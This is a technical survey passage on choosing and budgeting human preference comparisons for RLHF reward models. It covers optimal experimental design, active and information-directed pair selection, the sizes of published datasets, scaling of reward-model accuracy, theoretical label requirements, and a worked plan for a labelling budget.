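Annotation companies usually receive comparisons in large batches, so it is impractical to wait for each label before choosing the next comparison. In *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation*, Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024) therefore compute the whole D-optimal design in advance. They extend the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem from single vectors to matrices, because a labeller ranks $K$ answers to each question and the design must account for the feature differences between all pairs of answers. However many questions are available, an optimal design needs at most $d(d+1)/2$ different ones, which is 666 for 36 features.

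Mukherjee and colleagues tested the method, called Dope, on 2,000 questions from each of two public datasets, with rankings simulated from a fitted Plackett-Luce model. On Nectar, with five answers per question and 100 features, Dope ordered the answers as well after 150 rankings as APO did after 500. On Anthropic's data, with two answers per question and 36 features, Dope needed 300 labels to match what the best alternatives achieved with 1,000. Uniform sampling was one of those alternatives and did about as well as APO. The simulated labellers used exactly the features from which Dope computed its design, an advantage no real application would have. Mukherjee and colleagues also tried a design that adapts to the fitted rewards and saw no benefit for pairs.

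Scheid, Boursier and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Design for Reward Modeling in RLHF*, supply a lower bound to go with such designs. Their method, ODPO, finds near-optimal shares with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly shifts weight towards the most uncertain candidate. It collects all the labels and fits the reward once. The loss on the worst prompt is of order $d/\sqrt n$ up to logarithms, and for $d \ge 16$ and $n \ge d^2$ no way of choosing $n$ pairs can guarantee less than

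$$\frac{e^{-5}}{4}\cdot\frac{d}{\sqrt n}.$$

The upper and lower bounds have matching rates, but their constants are far apart. For 768 features and 590,000 comparisons, the lower bound is 0.0017 and the upper bound is about 85, although the assumptions already limit the loss to 2. The upper bound drops below 2 only at about two billion comparisons.

Scheid and colleagues also explain why the two best responses often make a poor pair. If their feature vectors are similar, the label contains little information, so comparing one of them with a bad response may be more informative. They also prove that the pool has to be known in advance. If prompts arrive one at a time in an arbitrary order, and the algorithm must choose a pair for each before seeing the next, no algorithm can guarantee that its worst-case loss goes to zero. This is because an important direction in feature space may occur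 in only one prompt, and its single label can favor the worse response.

### Weighting directions by what the policy does with them

D-optimality treats all directions in parameter space alike. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, instead choose pairs to minimise the trained policy's loss under the KL-regularised objective. They use direct preference optimization (DPO), where $\theta$ parameterises the policy itself.

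That loss equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{*})$, as an earlier derivation showed. For a small parameter error $\Delta$, the divergence is approximately $\tfrac12\Delta^{\top}F\Delta$, where

$$F = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi^{*}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi^{*}(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi^{*}(y \mid x)^{\top}\big]$$

is the Fisher information matrix of the policy. It measures how strongly the policy's output probabilities react to each parameter, so it weights each error by its effect on what the policy writes. Averaged over the label noise, the loss is then roughly proportional to

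$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(F\,\Sigma^{-1}\big).$$

Han and colleagues prove bounds of this form for large enough $n$: an upper bound for DPO and a lower bound for any method that trains on the same kind of pairs. For a policy whose log-probabilities are linear in features, $F$ is the covariance of the features under $\pi^{*}$, which also appeared in the earlier formula for the expected loss. Unlike that formula, their criterion leaves out $p(1-p)$ and puts its effect into the constants, so the gap between the upper and lower bounds widens as the reward range grows.

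The two-feature example shows the effect of the weights. Suppose that the two features are uncorrelated among the best policy's responses, with variance 0.25 for the first and 0.01 for the second. If a share $q$ of the labels goes to the first feature, the criterion is $0.25/q + 0.01/(1-q)$.

| Share of labels on the first feature | $\mathrm{tr}(F\Sigma^{-1})$ |
|---|---|
| 50% (D-optimal) | 0.52 |
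| 83% (optimal here) | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.38 |

The D-optimal split needs 44% more labels than the best split. The 90–10 split is now close to the best, although it was five times worse than the D-optimal split by the worst-case criterion.

Nobody knows $\pi^{*}$ before collecting labels, so the practical version computes $F$ from the reference policy. Its criterion is within a constant factor of the optimum, and this guarantee weakens the further $\pi^{*}$ is from the reference. In simulations, the practical version performed almost as well as a design that used $\pi^{*}$, and both beat uniform sampling. Choosing responses in proportion to their probability under the reference policy did worst, because it repeatedly compared the same few likely responses.

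The tests on language models used either small budgets and old models, or large budgets and existing pairs. With GPT-2-large and film reviews, 175 selected comparisons gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than 175 arbitrary ones. This held when choosing 175 of 1,000 prompts and when choosing one pair from eight responses to each of 175 prompts. With the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, the researchers selected 50% or 60% of 160,800 pairs from Anthropic's dataset, and GPT-4.1 judged the results. The selected pairs gave higher win rates than arbitrary ones. Comparisons with arbitrary choices test whether selection helps, but not whether weighting by $F$ improves on a D-optimal choice.

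### When the most uncertain pair is a poor choice

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine rules for selecting pairs of answers, using the same prompts for each. Thirty open-weight models from 12 families answered every prompt, and an ensemble of small networks on a frozen backbone estimated each answer's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate. Each rule picked one pair per prompt. A large language model then scored both answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following, and the answer with the higher average score counted as preferred.

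The table gives results for about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. Both result columns show gains over the same 8-billion-parameter starting model. The first column is the gain in average score on four benchmarks after DPO, and the second is the gain in a separately trained reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2. Melikidze and colleagues treat differences below 0.008 in the first column and below 0.02 in the second as noise.

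| Rule | Pair it selects | Answers scored per prompt | After DPO | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two answers | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | Best of four random answers and one of the others | 4 | +0.036 | +0.287 |
| MaxMin | Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | Answers of a large and a small Qwen 3 model | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | Widest interval on the win probability | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
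| DTS | Two answers that may be the best | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | A safe best answer and its strongest rival | 2 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | One answer that may be the best, one that may be the worst | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | Largest gap that the intervals allow | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

InfoMax, the purest form of uncertainty-based selection here, was no better than random pairs for the reward model after accounting for noise, and clearly worse after DPO. DeltaQwen always labels the 32-billion-parameter model's answer as better than the 0.6-billion-parameter model's, without using uncertainty or a judge. It gave the best result after DPO but was by far the worst source of data for a reward model, and it lost much of its advantage under IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO. Random pairs did well under both alternatives when the dataset was large.

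The two new rules, DRTS and DeltaUCB, did well at both tasks. DPO training on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected by these rules gave better results than training on 60,000 random pairs. The rules also came close to or beat MaxMin, with 120,000 scored answers instead of 1.8 million. Reward models improved more slowly and needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match those trained on a full dataset collected without active selection.

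Melikidze and colleagues attribute these rules' success to large differences in quality, which give a clearer training signal. DTS and MaxMinLCB also find good answers, but pair them with other good answers. The principle that near-certain choices contain little information assumes Bradley-Terry noise, but here a judge model compared average scores. DPO also used the selected pairs directly to change the policy, so a pair had to be a useful training example as well as an informative measurement.

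InfoMax may also have done badly because it builds the interval for a pair from the separate uncertainties of the two answers and ignores the errors they share. It can therefore select two paraphrases whose reward gap is almost certainly close to zero.

### Online exploration with a 9-billion-parameter model

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, avoid this problem by computing the uncertainty of the pair directly. The Google DeepMind team trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model on up to 200,000 prompts covering writing, coding, mathematics and other tasks, with one comparison per prompt. They used 1,000 other prompts for tuning and another 1,000 for the final evaluation. They compared four algorithms.

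| Algorithm | Policy that writes the responses | Pair that gets a label | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Initial policy | Two random samples | Once, after all labels |
| Periodic RLHF | Policy from the last retraining | Two random samples | Retrained every 25,600 labels |
| Online RLHF | Current policy | Two at random from 16 samples | After every 64 labels |
| Information-directed exploration | Current policy | Most uncertain pair from 16 samples | After every 64 labels |

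The information-directed version adds an epistemic neural network to the reward model. This is an ensemble of 100 small networks that share the language model's internal representation and add less than 5% to the number of parameters. For each of the 120 possible pairs of 16 responses, every network predicts the probability that one response wins. The algorithm sends the labeller the pair whose predictions have the largest variance across the networks. For a prompt asking whether a text was positive or negative, the least informative pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

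After each batch, the reward model and the policy both take a small step. For a response $y$ compared with $y'$, the policy update raises or lowers the log-probability of $y$ in proportion to

$$\hat p(y \succ y') - \tfrac12 + \varepsilon,$$

where $\hat p$ is the fitted win probability, and a penalty holds the policy near a running average of its earlier versions. The small positive constant $\varepsilon$, which the researchers call an affirmative nudge, turned out to be essential. Without it, online training improved for a while and then collapsed, and lowering the learning rate or returning to an earlier checkpoint cost performance.

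Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 labels to reach the same win rate against the initial model that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. Asghari and colleagues say earlier work on active exploration had reported two- to fivefold savings. Their tenfold figure is measured against offline RLHF, the weakest of the four algorithms. It also combines the effects of two changes, because offline RLHF neither updates the policy during data collection nor uses uncertainty. Comparing online RLHF with information-directed exploration isolates the effect of uncertainty. The researchers plot both curves and conclude that online learning and uncertainty each bring large gains, but they don't report how much each contributes.

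Their policy update may explain why selecting pairs by uncertainty worked here but failed in ActiveUltraFeedback. The labeller sees the most uncertain pair, which helps improve the reward model. The policy also trains on pairs made of the responses with the highest and lowest estimated rewards among the 16, and the large gap between them helps it improve. DPO on a fixed dataset has to use the same pairs for both purposes.

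A simulator, rather than people, labelled all of these comparisons. It scored both responses with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human choices, then drew the winner with the probability given by the Bradley-Terry formula. The labels therefore fit the assumed model exactly, with no cyclic preferences and no differences between annotators. The same simulator computed the win rates in the final evaluation, so they measure how well the policy does by the simulator's scores.

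Asghari and colleagues also predict a 1,000-fold gain, with one million labels doing the work of one billion. To get this figure they fitted the curve

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

to the win rates of each algorithm and extended both curves. The offline curve has to reach 5,000 times beyond the largest dataset in the experiment. Taken together, a tenfold gain at 20,000 labels and a 1,000-fold gain at one million imply that the exponent $b$ is about 2.2 times as large for information-directed exploration as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.8, the same starting point would lead to a gain of about 230.

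## How many comparisons are needed in practice (2017 to 2026)

Published systems have used from a few hundred human choices to millions of preference pairs. Christiano and colleagues collected 700 comparisons for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game, and they used 900 to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Their contractors took three to five seconds to judge each pair of clips, so no task required more than about five hours of human time.

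Comparing text takes longer. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues collected 64,832 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, which they report took thousands of hours. The InstructGPT paper, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), reports 33,000 training prompts, each with a ranking of four to nine responses. Splitting the rankings into pairs gives 198,000 to 1.2 million comparisons, which by the earlier calculation contain about as much information as 120,000 to 350,000 separate comparisons.

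Crowdworkers for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) talked with a model and chose between two replies at every turn. *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) reports 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness in this dataset, together about half the size of the public HH-RLHF collection.

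| Data | Year | Size | Who or what chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot tasks | 2017 | 700 comparisons per task | People |
| Atari games | 2017 | 5,500 comparisons per game | People |
| Reddit summaries | 2020 | 64,832 comparisons | People |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 33,000 rankings | People |
| Helpful and harmless assistant | 2022 | 86,000 comparisons | People |
| ActiveUltraFeedback | 2026 | about 60,000 comparisons | A language model |
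| Asghari and colleagues | 2026 | up to 200,000 comparisons | A simulator trained on human choices |

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) estimates that each comparison takes 1.5 minutes, plus 0.8 minutes of reading if labellers judge three pairs per passage. At that rate, the Reddit comparisons would take 2,500 hours, and the 26 million preference pairs behind some of the models in RewardUQ would take about a million hours. A dataset of that size almost has to rely on automatic labels or on votes that users have already cast. Automatic labelling can supply enough comparisons to make the random error very small, but the fitted reward model then converges to the judge model's preferences, and more labels cannot remove any difference between these and people's preferences.

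### What additional labels bought

A reward model can be useful with fairly few labels. Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 labels. On the robot tasks, training with 700 labels nearly matched training on the true reward, and training with 1,400 simulated labels did slightly better. Atari results were less consistent. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), doubling the labels from 3,400 to 6,800 raised the score in three of six games, lowered it in two and left it unchanged in one.

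For language tasks, Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons. Each doubling of the data raised validation accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and each doubling of model size raised it by about 1.8. Doubling the model size therefore improved accuracy about as much as tripling the number of comparisons. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* reports a similar pattern, with accuracy roughly linear in the logarithms of data size and model size.

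The formulas for a fixed number of parameters predict that the gain in accuracy shrinks quickly, because each doubling of the data halves both the error variance and the remaining shortfall in accuracy. The constant gain per doubling suggests instead that larger datasets let a model learn additional, rarer features of good answers as well as estimate the common ones more precisely. Going from 32,000 to 64,000 comparisons adds the same 1.1 points as going from 8,000 to 16,000, but requires four times as many new labels.

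The slope also depends on the data. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters on four public datasets of 30,000 to 200,000 examples. PKU-SafeRLHF had the largest average gain, 2.4 to 4.7 points per doubling. The larger models gained less from a doubling on every dataset. The paper also cites Llama 2, Meta's 2023 language model, whose reward accuracy was still rising at 2.9 million examples.

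On RewardBench, which tests reward models on tasks that may differ from their training data, more examples from the same dataset often brought no improvement and sometimes made the results worse. Training on 10,000 examples from PKU-SafeRLHF gave better results than training on 140,000 from HH-RLHF, and PKU-SafeRLHF was the best of the four datasets for safety tasks at every size. So accuracy on pairs like the training pairs can keep rising well beyond 100,000 labels, while accuracy on other tasks may stop improving at 10,000.

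That early plateau looks like a coverage problem. *Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du and colleagues, 2024) tested prompt coverage directly, though with mathematical solutions marked right or wrong instead of human comparisons. It varied the number of questions, up to 11,000, and the number of solutions per question, up to 40. For example, 55,000 labels could come from five solutions to every question or from 40 solutions to an eighth of the questions. Among datasets of equal size, those with more questions consistently produced better reward models. With 40 solutions per question, performance rose almost linearly with the number of questions.

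It also matters whether the comparisons cover the policy's own responses. When Christiano and colleagues used only labels from the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports a similar benefit from collecting comparisons during training. For Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one whose reward model was trained only on comparisons of the original model's responses. Collecting comparisons during training made little difference on the simpler task of continuing a text in a given style.

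Label noise mostly increases the number of comparisons needed. On most Atari games, human labels did about as well as, or slightly worse than, the same number of error-free simulated ones, and often matched a simulated set 40% smaller. Model size has a less consistent effect. Hou and colleagues found that a reward model with 32 billion parameters produced better policies than one with 9 billion on reasoning tasks, but worse ones on AlignBench, a test of general preferences. They suspect that the larger model overfitted noise in the preference labels. The choice of pairs can matter more than label noise or model size, as in the experiment where fewer than 20,000 labels gave results as good as 200,000.

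The later reinforcement-learning stage needs no human labels, and none of these curves covers the number of prompts it uses. Hou and colleagues gathered over 200,000 such prompts and found that the learned reward rose steadily while most reasoning scores levelled off early. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), performance fell when the share of newly collected training data rose from 10% to 20% or 50%.

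### What theory asks for

Suppose we freeze the 4,096 features that Liu and colleagues list for LLaMA 7B, fit one coefficient to each, and want the error of the reward to have a standard deviation of 0.2 among the sampling policy's responses to a prompt. The small-gap formula puts the error variance at $2d/n$, so

$$n = \frac{2 \times 4096}{0.2^2} \approx 205{,}000.$$

The worst-case bound of Zhu and colleagues limits the squared error of a reward gap, which is twice the error variance, or 0.08. Without the regularisation term and with the unknown constant set to 1, it asks for

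$$n = \frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{0.08\,\gamma^2}.$$

At $\delta = 0.05$, the explicit constants worked out earlier would raise this figure by only about 5%. The result depends almost entirely on the largest reward gap the model allows.

| Calculation for $d = 4096$ | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| Small-gap formula | 205,000 |
| Worst case, $R_{\max} = 1$ | 1.3 million |
| Worst case, $R_{\max} = 2$ | 4.6 million |
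| Worst case, $R_{\max} = 5$ | 1.2 billion |
| Worst case, $R_{\max} = 10$ | 25 trillion |

If $L$ bounds the length of a feature vector and $B$ the length of $\theta$, the largest gap is $2LB$. The bound requires 4.6 million comparisons at $LB = 1$ and 25 trillion at $LB = 5$.

Part of the difference from 205,000 comes from a step in the proof that allows the estimate to be twice as far from the truth as the noise would push it. This step multiplies the required number of labels by 4 at every reward range. The worst-case curvature accounts for the rest, a factor of 1.6 at $R_{\max} = 1$ and 1,400 at $R_{\max} = 5$.

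Agreement between labellers can be used to estimate the curvature $p(1-p)$ for real pairs. If two people choose independently with the same win probability $p$, they agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 1 - 2p(1-p)$. InstructGPT's labellers agreed 72.6% of the time, so $p(1-p)$ averaged about 0.137 instead of the 0.25 in the small-gap formula. If this factor is unrelated to the features, the requirement rises from 205,000 to about 370,000 comparisons, which is still far below the millions or billions needed in the worst case.

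It is still more than most of the human datasets contain, and the likely reason is that 4,096 features do not amount to 4,096 equally important unknowns. Zhu and colleagues remark that the features of meaningful text usually lie close to a low-dimensional surface. Let $\mu_j$ be the eigenvalues of the design covariance, and give the coefficients a normal prior with mean zero and precision $\tau$. For small gaps, the expected squared error of a gap is then

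$$\frac{4\,d_{\mathrm{eff}}}{n}, \qquad d_{\mathrm{eff}} = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j + 4\tau/n}.$$

A direction with a large eigenvalue adds almost one full parameter to this effective dimension, while one in which responses hardly differ adds almost nothing, because an error there barely changes any reward gap in the data. The next table uses $\tau = 1$, features scaled so that the mean squared reward gap is 1, and the same target error of 0.08.

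| Eigenvalues | Effective dimension | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | 3,770 | 188,000 |
| Proportional to $1/j$ | 2,810 | 140,000 |
| Proportional to $1/j^2$ | 18 | 900 |

The same 4,096 features can require 900 labels or nearly 200,000, depending on how steeply the eigenvalues fall. Pretraining reduces the number of labels needed if a few directions in the resulting features separate good answers from bad ones. The saving also depends on the prior being right, because if a feature rarely differs between the sampled responses, the fit leaves its coefficient near zero even when people care about it a lot.

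### Why held-out accuracy is a weak check

Most of the learning curves above plot the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred response the higher score. This share does not depend on the size of the reward gaps. Halving every reward leaves it unchanged but has the same effect on the trained policy as doubling $\beta$.

When Shen and colleagues reversed 30% of the training labels at random, the reward models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, but their predicted win probabilities moved towards 0.5. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these reversals change a win probability $p$ to $0.3 + 0.4p$, so with unlimited data a reward gap of 1 shrinks to 0.37 and a gap of 2 to 0.63. The order of the responses, which is all that accuracy measures, stays the same.

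Moderate errors in individual gaps also reduce accuracy only slightly, because they change the order only when two responses are nearly equal, and labellers are then nearly indifferent. Reaching an error of 0.2 per response would take 205,000 labels. If true gaps follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.5, that error lowers accuracy by only about 0.5 percentage points, and an error twice as large lowers it by about 2.

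Ordinary test sets can barely detect such differences. The table assumes an accuracy of 70% and, for comparing two models, that exactly one of them is right on 10% of the pairs.

| Test pairs | Standard error of one accuracy | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.0 points | 1.4 points |
| 5,000 | 0.65 points | 0.45 points |

Detecting the 1.1-point gain that Stiennon and colleagues got from doubling their training data would take about 3,200 test pairs at the usual 5% significance level, and more if several pairs come from the same prompt.

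Disagreement among labellers also limits accuracy, but the limit can be higher than the agreement rate. If a labeller prefers the first response with probability $p$, a perfect model predicts the choice correctly with probability $p$ or $1-p$, whichever is larger. With an agreement rate of 72.6%, the best possible accuracy is 83.6% if every pair is equally difficult, but only 72.6% if labellers all agree on some pairs and split evenly on the rest. InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of their training labellers 72.4% of the time, so they may have been roughly at the limit or as much as 11 points below it. Accuracy fell to 69.6% for a group of labellers whose choices were not in the training data, and more labels from the original group might not recover this loss.

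The most serious weakness of testing on held-out pairs is that they usually come from the old sampling policy. On pairs of summaries written by the trained policies, Stiennon and colleagues' reward models agreed with labellers only 62% of the time. Some of that drop may be because two good summaries are harder to tell apart. But when the researchers optimised harder against an earlier reward model, its scores eventually became negatively correlated with human preferences, and no test on the original pairs would have shown this.

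### Planning a labelling budget

The formulas are accurate enough for planning if their inputs are estimated from a small pilot study. The example below fits a reward that is linear in frozen features.

1. Collect a pilot sample. Generate many pairs from the sampling policy and have two people label each of 2,000 pairs. Suppose they agree 72.6% of the time. The average of $p(1-p)$ is then 0.137, with a standard error of 0.005. (If labellers have different tastes, this is only a rough average.)

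2. Estimate the information matrix $I$. The feature differences need no labels, so thousands of unlabelled pairs can supply the design covariance. Suppose that 200 directions contain nearly all of the variation between responses, and keep only those. If $p(1-p)$ is unrelated to the features, $I$ is about $0.137 \times 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(\phi)$, where $\pi$ is the sampling policy. Otherwise, fit the pilot labels and weight each pair by its own fitted $p(1-p)$.

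3. Set the target error under the policy that training should produce. The loss in the KL-regularised objective is about $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward error among that policy's responses. With $\beta = 1$ and a tolerable loss of 0.02, $\sigma$ is 0.2.

4. Compute the required number of labels. Train a preliminary policy on the pilot reward, or use best-of-$m$ sampling, and measure the covariance of its features, $\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{new}}(\phi)$. Then

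$$n = \frac{\mathrm{tr}\big(\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{new}}(\phi)\,I^{-1}\big)}{\sigma^2}.$$

Suppose the new policy's responses vary as much as the old ones in 180 of the directions and have four times the variance in the other 20. The trace is $(180 + 20 \times 4)/0.274 = 949$, so $n$ is about 23,700. At 2.3 minutes per comparison, collecting them takes about 910 hours. If half of the pairs come from the preliminary policy instead, $n$ falls to about 19,300, because those pairs contain more information about the 20 directions with higher variance.

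5. Check the result on fresh responses. After training, have people compare several thousand new pairs, each with one response from the new policy and one from the old, and group them by fitted reward gap. In each group, the share of wins should match the prediction to within sampling error.

The last step tests the assumptions behind the first four, including the choice of 200 directions and the Bradley-Terry model itself. Suppose the reward model predicts that the new policy wins 80% of a group of 1,000 pairs, but people choose it only 65% of the time. The standard error is 1.5 points, so chance cannot explain the difference. The predicted gap in log-odds is 1.39, but the observed gap is about 0.62. Another 20,000 labels on the old policy's responses probably would not fix this error, so the next batch should come from the new policy's responses, and the features may also need to change.
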